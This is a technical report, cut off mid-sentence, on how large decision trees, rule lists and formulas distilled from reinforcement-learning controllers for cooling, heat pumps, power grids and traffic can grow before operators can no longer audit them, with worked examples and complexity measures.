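# How large a decision tree or rule set can grow before operators can no longer audit it

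## Decision trees, rule sets and formulas as controllers, and what auditing one involves

An automatic controller reads measurements from a physical system and sets something in response, such as the speed of a pump, the output of a chiller or the way lines connect at a substation. Its policy is the rule that gives its action for every state of that system. Engineers have long written policies by hand, as thresholds and short formulas. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do the same work, but a network stores its policy as thousands or even millions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a description of what the controller will do. One remedy is to copy the network into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a formula. An operator (a person responsible for running the plant, who need not know any machine learning) could then audit the copy. Auditing means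 examining the copy to determine what it will do over a range of states and to find where it would act wrongly.

The problem with such copies is their size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report that they often remain too complex for people to understand, and Rieder (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same problem with trees that represent safety filters. How large is too large depends on what the reader has to do with the tree, and auditing covers several different jobs, as a small example shows.

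### A cooling controller written three ways

Take an invented cooling unit for a room of servers. It has three sensors: room temperature, outside temperature, and the heat load of the servers in kilowatts. Its policy, as a decision tree, looks like this:

```
Is the room above 27 °C?
├─ yes: Is the outside air above 20 °C?
│       ├─ yes: run at 100%
│       └─ no:  run at 30%
└─ no:  Is the heat load above 40 kW?
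        ├─ yes: Is the outside air above 20 °C?
        │       ├─ yes: run at 70%
        │       └─ no:  run at 40%
        └─ no:  run at 20%
```

Each test and each end point is a node. The end points, which hold the actions, are called leaves. This tree has four tests and five leaves, so it has nine nodes. With the room at 26 °C, the outside air at 25 °C and a load of 60 kW, the reader answers no, yes, yes and arrives at 70%. That sequence of tests is a path, and the number of tests on the longest path, here three, is the tree's depth.

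The same policy fits into a rule list, which the reader takes in order until one rule applies:

1. If the room is above 27 °C and the outside air is above 20 °C, run at 100%.
2. If the room is above 27 °C, run at 30%.
3. If the load is 40 kW or less, run at 20%.
4. If the outside air is above 20 °C, run at 70%.
5. Otherwise, run at 40%.

The rules are short because each one applies only when none of those above it does. A rule set has no order, so every rule must state its full conditions, and the last would become "if the room is at 27 °C or below, the load is above 40 kW and the outside air is at 20 °C or below, run at 40%".

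A formula for a similar controller could be

output (%) = 10 × room + 2 × outside + 0.5 × load − 270,

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut off at those limits. For the reading above it also gives 70%. It is not an exact copy of the tree, since it changes smoothly where the tree jumps. Where a controller must pick from a few separate actions, one formula per action will do: Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for a simulated car as three weighted sums of position and speed, and the largest sum selects the action.

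All four tests in the cooling tree are axis-aligned, meaning each compares one variable with one threshold. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several variables, for example whether the room is more than 5 degrees warmer than the outside air. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) allows only differences between two variables, on the grounds that people still find a difference easy to grasp. Oblique splits can make a policy much smaller. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) prunes a bridge-maintenance policy to one test and two leaves, and notes that an agency could add its own trigger, such as rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of an element is in the worst condition grade.

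The cooling example is small but not unrealistic. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) uses trees with 3 to 31 tests to choose among five power levels for a heat pump. The trees have four inputs: the hour, the room and outside temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature.

### From a trained network to a readable copy

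The heat pump's original policy was a trained network, and researchers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning. A simulator presents a state, the network outputs an action, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the result. For the heat pump, the reward was minus the sum of added discomfort and 100 times the electricity cost. Over many steps, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards slightly less.

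In distillation, the researcher runs a network that has already been trained, records the states it reaches and the action it takes in each, and fits a tree to that table. The usual fitting algorithm finds the test that best separates the actions, splits the table in two, and repeats the search in each part until it reaches a size limit or has no actions left to separate. An imperfect copy drifts into states that the network seldom visited. Many methods therefore run the copy in the simulator, record what the network would have done in the resulting states, and fit again. In 2025 experiments by Kohler and colleagues, copies fitted only to the network's own states did worse.

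A tree distilled from a neural network is still a different policy from the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that switches connections in a simulated power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. An audit of the tree covers only the tree's decisions, so it protects the system only if the tree is the controller.

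Operators and companies want a readable copy for safety, regulatory and commercial reasons. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, argue that nobody can deploy these networks under strict safety or regulatory constraints unless a human operator can inspect the policy. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, warns that a lack of explainability makes it hard to diagnose and correct errors or to audit a system properly, and that this can lead to longer recovery times and safety risks. Dmitruka and Freivalds want grid engineers to be able to challenge an action and to justify it afterwards. Van Puyvelde and colleagues write that energy companies have hesitated over opaque controllers because they are accountable for what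 their products do.

Operators can also keep control of a system they cannot read. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe neural networks that ran the cooling in several Google data centres with no readable copy. Software checked every action against limits the operators had set, and the operators could switch back to conventional rules at any moment. One operator was quite happy with the change: "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Such limits stop actions that cross them, but they do not help anyone foresee a poor action within them, as a readable policy might.

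### Two senses of simulatability

A model that a person can work through is usually called "simulatable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses the term in a strict sense, to mean that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton suggests that the person should therefore be able to take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. For a tree, these two demands differ, as Lipton also notes. A person can work out one output by following a single path, but has to read the whole tree to take in the model.

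A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes. If it is perfectly balanced, doubling the number of leaves adds only one test to each path, so a path of ten tests can belong to a tree of 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes. Each doubling barely affects someone tracing one decision but gives someone reading the whole tree twice as much to read. Real trees are lopsided, and in the worst case the longest path has K − 1 tests. The grid tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, although a tree with that many leaves can have a depth of only 7.

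Rule lists are harder to trace. The last rule applies only if every earlier one has failed, so tracing a single output can require reading the whole list. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) states more generally that if there were a very large number of simple rules, a person could not calculate the decision by thought alone.

Later authors have not always kept the two senses apart. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) combines them in one definition, which requires that a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. Topin and colleagues use only the whole-model sense, and apply it only to sufficiently small trees. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective and suggests that human limits confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to set a size limit. It does leave room for the claim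 that a compact network may be easier to understand than a deep tree.

Some trees are called interpretable for other reasons. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) turned a building's heating and cooling controller into trees of 1,199 and 3,291 nodes for two cities. They called the trees "fully interpretable" because each test compares only one input with a threshold. Lipton calls this property decomposability, meaning that every part has a plain meaning. Being able to understand each node individually is no reason to think that a person could hold all 3,291 in mind.

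### Four tasks under one word

"Audit" can also mean several things. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) treats maximum depth as a bound on the longest path an auditor must trace, so auditing means following single decisions. An operator who wants to know whether a controller is safe to switch on needs much more than that. Auditing involves four tasks that should be considered separately.

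| Task | A question about the cooling unit | What the reader has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Following one decision | Why is it running at 70% now? | One path |
| Understanding the whole policy | How does it respond to weather and load in general? | All the leaves, and how they relate |
| Finding a fault | Is there a state in which it acts wrongly? | Leaves, until a bad one turns up, with some knowledge of the plant |
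| Confirming a property | Is it true that output never falls as the room warms? | Every leaf that the property touches |

The cooling tree contains a fault. When the outside air is at 10 °C and the load is 60 kW, the unit runs at 40% at a room temperature of 26.9 °C but at only 30% at 27.1 °C, so it cools less just as the room gets too hot. Anyone can trace either decision correctly in a few seconds, and neither looks wrong alone, since cool outside air plausibly makes cooling easier. An operator could trace fifty decisions correctly and still miss the fault, because it shows only when someone compares two leaves on opposite sides of the first test.

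A tree with five leaves has 10 pairs of leaves to compare, and a tree with a hundred has 4,950. Many pairs are not neighbours and need no comparison, so these counts are upper bounds, but they suggest that the work of finding this sort of fault can grow much faster than the tree.

With the 30% leaf changed to 60%, the tree's output never falls as the room warms while the other two readings stay the same. Room temperature appears only in the first test, so proving this by hand takes four comparisons. When the room warms past 27 °C, the output rises from 70% to 100%, from 40% to 60%, from 20% to 100% or from 20% to 60%, depending on the other readings. Formal verification carries out this kind of proof by computer. The formula's output never falls either, which is clear at a glance because the number multiplying room temperature is positive. But computing one output from the formula takes more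 arithmetic than following any path through the tree, so which form is easier to audit depends on the task.

An auditor can refute a property by finding one bad state, but cannot confirm it by finding good ones, however many there are. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) had a tree that earned a perfect score at a simplified game of Pong, yet their verification program found a starting position from which it lost. In the grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds describe their tree as easy to audit, and it is, in the sense that an engineer can follow its decisions. But in one test scenario it briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its rated loading, and they did no formal verification.

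Reading a tree is not enough to confirm properties that also depend on the system being controlled. For example, confirming that "the room never passes 30 °C" also requires a model of how the room heats up. An and colleagues checked both the tree alone and its effect on the room. One check on the tree required the controller to set a target above the room temperature whenever the room was too cold. A program tested every relevant leaf and corrected 88 of them in the larger tree. They could only estimate the probability that the room would then stay comfortable, which was about 95% based on sampling.

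Studies that test people on models make some of the same distinctions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) separates predicting an output, verifying a given output, and judging whether a changed input would alter it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people for a formula's output and for how it behaved as one variable moved through an interval. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) adds a task on "forbidden features", inputs that a model should not use, which is closer to finding faults. Most of these tasks stay close to a single decision. Even answering "what if" questions seems to be a separate skill from tracing. Participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) answered them much faster than they traced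 the model, which suggests that they reasoned about the change instead of recomputing everything. Good results at tracing are therefore weak evidence that the same people understand the policy as a whole.

### Days before start-up, minutes during operation

The time available for an audit matters as much as the task. Before deployment, an engineer may have days, can run a verification program on the tree, and can edit a leaf and check again. During operation, the operator has only the time between control steps to notice an odd action, work out where it came from and decide whether to override it. That interval is 15 minutes for the building controller of An and colleagues, and five minutes for the simulated grid and Google's cooling system.

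That is mostly the first task, following one decision, and a tree suits it far better than a network does. Some participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* needed more than 30 minutes, or six control steps on the grid, to work through a neural network by hand. An operator may well be able to follow a path of 18 tests in five minutes, but almost certainly cannot compare that path with the rest of a 100-leaf tree in that time. A fault like the one in the cooling unit therefore has to be found before start-up or from the plant's behaviour.

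Even the quick check tires people if they have to repeat it at every step. Google's operators at first carried out the AI's recommendations themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision, and Google moved to letting the AI act directly, with automatic checks on each action and operators free to step in.

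## Why distilled policies that perform well grow large

A decision tree divides the possible states of a plant into boxes and assigns one action to each box. The boundaries between a neural network's actions seldom run along the sides of boxes, so a tree that copies the network closely needs many small boxes. This is probably the main reason distilled trees grow large, but the training data, the type of action and the fitting algorithm also affect their size. VIPER, a widely used distillation method, can reduce tree size by choosing better training states.

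### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER in 2018. Besides the trained network, it needs an estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. Many training algorithms produce this estimate anyway. Where none exists, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. The method then repeats five steps:

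1. Run the current policy in the simulator several times and record the states it reaches. In the first round the current policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add the results to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total future reward from following the network, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of taking the worst action in that state.
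4. Draw a new sample from the records, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to the sample with the ordinary algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds with 10 runs in each. Without steps 3 and 4, VIPER is essentially DAgger, an older method, so comparing the two shows what the weights contribute.

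An invented example shows why weights make trees smaller. Suppose a cooling controller's records contain 900 states in mild weather and 100 when the servers are close to overheating. The worst action loses 0.1 units of future reward in a mild state and 8 units in a hot one. The hot states are 10% of the records but carry 800 of the 890 units of weight, so they make up about 90% of the new sample. Without weights, the fitting algorithm would use many of its tests to reproduce the network's choices in mild weather, when one fan speed is almost as good as another. With weights, it fits the hot states first, and a smaller tree can earn the same reward.

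Counting how often a tree agrees with its network can be badly misleading. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor where the best policy walks left and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left differs from the best one only on that square but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere but earns nearly as much, T − α with α below 1, at the other end. The two policies are equally simple, and only the weighted measure ranks the one that always goes right higher. In theory, weighting also tightens the limit on how far the copy's reward can fall short of the network's. With weights, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps in a run, whereas without them it can grow with the square of that number. This guarantee does not strictly apply to trees, because their fitting problem lacks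 convexity, which the proof requires, so the case for weighting when fitting trees rests on experiments.

The experiments on Pong show a large saving. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and noted the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

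VIPER needed about a tenth as many nodes as DAgger to reach a perfect score, but even with VIPER, gaining the last point made the tree six times larger. Tree size also varied greatly between tasks. A tree of 3 nodes (one test and two leaves) was enough for a perfect score at keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

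Weighting helps most where a few states matter far more than the rest. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, compares trees fitted with and without VIPER's weights. For the cooling tower, the weighted tree earned 93% of the network's reward and the unweighted one 92%. For the server cabinets, the figures were 98% and 89%. The weights may have made so little difference for the cooling tower because its network seems to respond mainly to the wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach). Even with weights, the cooling-tower tree had 1,695 nodes.

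### A diagonal boundary in steps

Suppose a controller has two inputs, x and y, each scaled from 0 to 1, and switches a pump on whenever y is greater than x. The boundary between "on" and "off" is the diagonal of a unit square. A tree with one oblique split, which tests whether y − x is above 0, reproduces this boundary exactly with three nodes. Axis-aligned splits can only cut the square vertically or horizontally, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

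To build the staircase, divide the square into k columns of equal width, and cut each column horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles per column. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). The total error over all 2k triangles is

2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

An error of 1% therefore requires 25 columns. The tree needs 24 tests to separate the columns and another 25 for the horizontal cuts, which makes 49 tests and 50 leaves. Halving the error doubles the leaves to 100. The tree can still be shallow, since five tests are enough to find the right column and a sixth gives the action. But the rule "on when y is greater than x" appears nowhere in the tree, and a reader would have to work it out from 49 thresholds.

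*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a trained tree. A simulated agent has to leave a square grid through a door on the left or the right, and the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 on a 10 by 10 grid. With one oblique split, 3 nodes were enough on every grid.

Neural networks normally produce sloping boundaries because each layer computes weighted sums. Such boundaries are also common in physical systems, where the difference between two temperatures often matters more than either one. In *LC-Opt*'s cooling tower, efficiency depends on the gap between the water temperature and the wet-bulb temperature. The distilled tree tests these two variables repeatedly, both near the top and just above the leaves. This pattern looks very much like a staircase, and tests on the gap itself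 could plausibly replace many of those 1,695 nodes.

The problem gets much worse as more variables take part in the boundary. Suppose the pump switches on when the last variable exceeds the average of the others. For three variables, the columns stand on a square grid, and for four they stand on a cubic one. With equal columns and one cut in each, an error of at most 1% requires:

| Variables in the boundary | Columns | Leaves, axis-aligned | Leaves, one oblique split |
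|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 17² = 289 | 578 | 2 |
| 4 | 14³ = 2,744 | 5,488 | 2 |

Each extra variable makes the tree about ten times larger. A more efficient arrangement of boxes could save some leaves, but the number of leaves would still grow roughly as (1/error)^(d − 1) for d variables.

Real trees can be much smaller than this calculation implies. A sensor that doesn't affect the network's output adds nothing to the boundary, so a plant with fifty sensors does not necessarily need an enormous tree. The calculation also assumes that all states occur equally often, but most plants stay within a small part of their range. If only reward in normal operation matters, the tree has to be accurate only there.

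### More data, finer actions and wasted tests

A tree grown until it separates all the recorded actions gets larger as the number of records increases. If the boundary between two actions is diagonal, the tree approximates it with steps, leaving small triangles where it chooses the wrong action. Finer steps stop helping once these triangles contain no records. A triangle's area shrinks with the square of its width, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the number of records. Four times the data gives a tree about twice as large, and with more variables the growth is closer to proportional. VIPER adds records in every round, so its later trees have more detail to fit.

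Inconsistent labels can make this worse. In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded three actions per state, drawn at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. Besides their 100-leaf tree, they trained a random forest, a collection of 100 trees that decide together, without the 100-leaf limit. Its trees averaged 954 leaves, and the whole forest had 190,628 nodes. The forest agreed with the network's preferred action in only 63.3% of test states, well below the single tree's rate, and earned almost exactly the same reward as that tree. The researchers suspect that the forest averaged over the contradictory labels, while the small tree kept to the most common actions.

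Continuous actions also make trees grow. A leaf usually holds one fixed output, so a tree can follow a smooth response only in steps. If a controller raises a pump's speed steadily from 0 to 100% as a room warms, a tree needs 50 leaves, each covering 2 percentage points, to stay within 1 point of it. If the speed depends on a weighted sum of three variables, as in the formula for the cooling unit, the 49 boundaries between neighbouring speeds also slope, and the tree has to approximate each one with a separate staircase of single-variable splits.

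Half-cheetah combines these difficulties, since its controller sets continuous forces at six joints. Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves, and their half-cheetah tree earned only 56% of its network's reward. Bastani and colleagues' tree had 4,879 leaves and earned 96% of its network's reward, though the comparison is rough because the two networks were different. Continuous actions do not always require so many leaves. Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree for a simulated swimmer, which also has continuous actions, matched its network exactly.

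Trees also grow when they have to represent more than the choice of action. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, criticise earlier methods that trained trees to predict the value of every action accurately. For example, running a pump may be the right choice in many states but be worth much more in some than in others. A tree that predicts values needs tests to separate those states, even though the action is the same in all of them. Roth and colleagues trained their trees directly instead of copying a network, and added a test only when they expected it to raise the reward enough. In a simulated robot-navigation task, their trees had roughly a tenth as many nodes as those of an earlier method and earned more reward.

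Some tests don't change any decision. The usual fitting algorithm chooses tests that make the resulting groups purer, and a common measure of impurity is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action in a group. Suppose a group has 80 "on" records and 20 "off" records, which gives an impurity of 0.32. A test might split it into one group of 50 "on" records and another of 30 "on" and 20 "off". The average impurity falls to 0.24, so the test looks useful, yet both leaves output "on". Ringer and Tokic found pairs of leaves like this in their distilled trees and suggest that they arise because the distillation method does not penalise unnecessary splits. Merging the two leaves makes the tree smaller without changing its decisions.

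The algorithm also greedily picks the best next test, without considering what later tests could achieve together. Suppose a valve should open when exactly one of two tanks is more than half full. Three tests are enough for this policy. But if all combinations of levels are equally common, neither level alone predicts the right action, so a first test at the halfway mark scores no better than any other. The algorithm may split at an arbitrary level instead and need extra tests to recover.

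A greedy algorithm also tends to use whatever size it is allowed. Ringer and Tokic report that a much smaller tree would have been enough for balancing a pole on a cart, but the tree kept growing as they raised the limit. Their tree for driving a simulated car out of a valley, however, never exceeded 340 leaves, even with 2,048 allowed, presumably because there were no more actions to separate. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to 100,000 records with 50 input variables. Each agent's tree had about 1,800 tests with a depth limit of 15 and about 4,200 with a limit of 20. Even some of VIPER's small Pong trees seem to have grown to their limit, since 31 and 127 nodes are the sizes of full trees with depths of 4 and 6.

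The size of a published tree can depend as much on the researchers' settings as on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) distilled one network that chooses the quality of streamed video and another that schedules data-centre traffic. The researchers varied the number of leaves from 10 to 5,000, and accuracy changed by no more than 10%. In *MAVIPER* (2022), a multi-agent version of VIPER, Milani, Zhang and colleagues set a maximum depth of 6 in advance because people generally consider small trees interpretable. That depth allows at most 64 leaves, regardless of the network.

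### Sizes reported for infrastructure

Some recent infrastructure controllers use very small policies. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses trees to decide how much computing effort a language-model service should devote to each class of request. Instead of copying a neural network, the trees copy a policy that the researchers computed by dynamic programming, which works backwards from future costs. *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) searches directly for short formulas to control traffic signals, so it shows how compact a good policy can be but not how long a distilled formula would become. The table lists these with the heat-pump, building and power-grid controllers introduced earlier and the three cooling trees in *LC-Opt*.

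| System | Source | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model service | *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* | 1 to 8 leaves per tree |
| Traffic signals | Liao and colleagues | At most 6 operators in a formula |
| Heat pump | Van Puyvelde and colleagues | 7 to 63 nodes |
| Power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 199 nodes |
| Building heating and cooling | An and colleagues | 1,199 and 3,291 nodes |
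| Data-centre coolant supply | *LC-Opt* | 1,659 nodes |
| Data-centre cooling tower | *LC-Opt* | 1,695 nodes |
| Data-centre coolant valves | *LC-Opt* | 3,985 nodes |

*LC-Opt* reports 830 nodes and 1,659 leaves for the coolant-supply tree. These numbers must be swapped, because a binary decision tree with 830 leaves has 1,659 nodes in total. The longest paths in the three cooling trees have 17, 17 and 28 tests, and the paper omits the complete trees because of their size.

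Most of the controllers that stay small have few actions to choose from or rely on a few of them. The heat-pump trees, for example, choose among five power levels. In the language-model service, the best policy for some classes of request is a single fixed setting, so the tree is one leaf. The power grid has 219 possible actions, but two of them dominate the network's choices in stressed states, and one of the distilled tree's 100 leaves covers 89.6% of the records.

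The traffic formulas are short for a different reason. Much of the policy is in the fixed procedure around them. One formula multiplies the share of road capacity taken up by vehicles on the incoming lane by the square of the number of vehicles close to the junction, scaled by the total there. The controller computes this score for every movement of traffic through the junction, adds up the scores for each possible combination of green lights, and chooses the combination with the highest total. Comparing totals also produces sloping and curved boundaries without extra terms in the formula, whereas an axis-aligned tree would have to approximate each boundary with a staircase of splits.

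The large trees in *LC-Opt* set temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions on continuous scales. The valve tree is more than twice as large as either of the others but copies its network less closely than the coolant-supply tree does, accounting for about 74% of the variation in the network's outputs compared with about 90%. *LC-Opt* attributes this to the difficulty of sampling the valve settings, so an even larger tree might not fix the problem.

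An earlier controller for network cards handled a continuous output differently, by adding together the outputs of several small trees. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022) describes a policy for adjusting transmission rates that had to fit into a few hundred bytes of memory. A single tree small enough to fit performed poorly, so the researchers used up to ten trees, each with a depth of at most four. Ten such trees have at most 160 leaves in total but can produce far more than 160 different outputs. This saves a lot of space, but a reader has to follow ten paths and add the results to explain one action.

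The researchers capped the size of most of the small trees in the table, so their sizes alone do not prove that the tasks are simple. Their rewards, however, show that small trees can do these tasks. In two of the language-model cases, trees with at most eight leaves earned rewards within 0.5% of those of the policy they copied, and in a third case they earned 3.7% more. The 100-leaf grid tree earned 23% more than its network. For the liquid-cooling trees, the node counts reflect only what one fitting procedure produced, and much smaller trees might do nearly as well.

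## Ways of measuring how complex a policy is

Researchers use at least half a dozen measures of policy complexity, and these can rank the same two trees in opposite orders. Whether a tree counts as large therefore depends on the measure. For example, the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds has 199 nodes, but tracing one of its decisions takes at most 18 tests, and a single leaf covers 89.6% of the recorded states.

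### Two trees with eight leaves

Two invented trees that set the speed of a cooling fan each have seven tests and eight leaves, with a different speed at each leaf. One is a balanced tree that tests only room temperature, with a threshold at every degree from 21 to 27 °C. It starts at 24 °C and halves the remaining range with each further test, so every path has three tests. The other is a chain that checks seven different sensors in turn. At each test except the last, one answer leads to a leaf and the other to the next test, so the leaves lie 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 tests from the top.

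| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain | Audit task it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes (tests plus leaves) | 15 | 15 | Understanding the whole policy |
| Leaves | 8 | 8 | Finding a fault, confirming a property |
| Maximum depth (tests on the longest path) | 3 | 7 | Following one decision, at worst |
| Average path, all leaves equally common | 3 | 4.4 | Following a decision from a leaf picked at random |
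| Average path, 90% of states in one leaf | 3 | 1.4 | Following an ordinary decision |
| Conditions needed to explain a decision, averaged over leaves | 1.75 | 4.4 | Justifying one decision |
| Distinct variables on a path, averaged over leaves | 1 | 4.4 | Justifying one decision |
| Distinct variables in the whole tree | 1 | 7 | Understanding the whole policy |

Papers define even the simplest of these measures, the node count, differently. Murphy and Pazzani, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, count only the tests as nodes, which would give each of these trees 7 nodes instead of 15. A reader who compares published sizes without checking the definition can be wrong by a factor of about two.

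The average path length is the number of tests that a typical decision passes through. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, define it as the sum of w × depth over all leaves, where w is the weight of the states that reach a leaf. If the weights are shares that add up to 1 and all leaves are equally common, the chain's average is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 35/8 ≈ 4.4.

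If 90% of states leave at the first test and the rest spread evenly over the other seven leaves, it is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 7 ≈ 1.4.

The balanced tree's average stays at 3 however the states are distributed. This tree is simpler than the chain by maximum depth and by the unweighted average, but the chain becomes simpler by the weighted average once about 48% of states leave it at its first test. Such uneven use does occur, as in the grid tree, which has one dominant leaf.

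The weighted average is the right measure for checking ordinary decisions. But operators probably look up a decision mostly because it seems odd, and in the chain the unusual decisions come from the other seven leaves, which are 4.9 tests deep on average. Someone searching for faults also has to read a leaf that covers 1% of states as carefully as one that covers 90%. Souza and colleagues mention a measure from an earlier survey, called question depth, that allows for this. It is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a particular question. For a question about the whole policy, it is the maximum depth.

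### Conditions and variables behind one decision

A path can have more tests than its explanation needs. When the room is at 20 °C, the balanced tree tests whether it is above 24, then 22, then 21 °C. The last answer makes the other two redundant, so the explanation needs only the condition that the room is at 21 °C or below. The six leaves in the middle of the range need two conditions each, such as "above 22 °C and at most 23 °C". In any axis-aligned tree, all the tests of one variable on a path reduce to a range with at most two ends. A path that tests three variables therefore needs at most six conditions, even if it has twenty tests.

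Souza and colleagues count only the distinct variables on a path, which they call the explanation size. They compare two trees of the same size and similar accuracy, fitted to the same data, and pick one leaf from each. Both leaves give the same answer and cover about 11,500 records, but one leaf's explanation involves ranges for three variables and the other's involves a range for only one.

A tree that relies on few variables may have to test each of them many times, so using few variables can conflict with keeping paths short. Souza and colleagues prove that this conflict is limited. For any table of n records that a tree can classify without error, some tree has the fewest possible variables on its worst path and a depth of at most twice the minimum plus log₂ n. With 1,000 records, log₂ n is about 10 tests. They also prove that, for some tables, no tree can do much better on depth without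 using more variables. Even a perfect fitting algorithm therefore could not always minimise both measures, so someone has to choose between them.

The complexity of rules is usually measured by counting the rules and their total conditions, and the results depend heavily on the format. The five-leaf cooling policy from the beginning of this report has four tests as a tree, five rules with five conditions in total as a rule list, and five rules with twelve conditions as a rule set. The list is less compact than it looks because some conditions are implied by the order of the rules. Its fourth rule, "if the outside air is above 20 °C, run at 70%", has one printed condition, but a correct explanation of that decision needs three: the room is at 27 °C or below, the load is above 40 kW, and the outside air is above 20 °C.

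Tests that can express more also shorten a policy. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024) compares three ways of turning measurements into true-or-false statements, and measures a formula's length by counting all its statements and connectives ("and", "or", "not"). Formulas were shorter when the statements could express more, although the more expressive methods also ran out of computing time at shorter lengths. Oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of measurements, shorten a tree in the same way. A split on 50 sensors counts as one node but takes 50 multiplications, 49 additions and a comparison to work out by hand. Node counts are therefore comparable only between trees that use the same kind of test.

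### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*). For a distilled tree, the second part amounts to a list of the recorded states in which the tree chooses a different action from the network.

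Suppose the plant has eight sensors, 16 possible thresholds for each, and eight fan speeds. One bit per node shows whether it is a test or a leaf. Each test needs 3 bits for the sensor and 4 for the threshold, and each leaf needs 3 bits for the speed. Either eight-leaf tree then takes

15 + 7 × 7 + 8 × 3 = 88 bits.

If the tree is wrong in some of the 1,024 recorded states, each exception takes another 13 bits, 10 to identify the state and 3 for the correct speed. An additional test and its leaf take 12 bits, so adding them shortens the total description if they correct even one record.

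This code gives the balanced tree and the chain the same length, so it ignores the differences in shape that matter to someone tracing a decision. A different code could separate them. For instance, one that used fewer bits for repeated variables would favour the balanced tree. The best size also depends on the amount of data. A test that corrects one state in 10,000 increases the total description length with 1,024 records but reduces it with a million. Description length is a sensible way to decide whether the data justify another test, but it doesn't show how large a tree a reader can manage.

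The shortest description is not always the easiest to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a comic example from Randall Munroe, in which directions tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. These directions are short but would be hard to follow while driving.

Learning algorithms favour small models mainly because small models tend to predict better, though this holds only roughly. Murphy and Pazzani built every decision tree that fitted 20 examples of a rule whose smallest correct tree has eight tests. On average, trees with seven tests made fewer errors on new examples than trees with six, and trees with five made fewer than trees with four. But when they picked two fitting trees of different sizes at random, the smaller was more likely to be more accurate.

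### Length, nesting and operators in formulas

A formula has no paths, so its simplest measure is length: the number of variables, constants and operations in it. The cooling formula from the first section,

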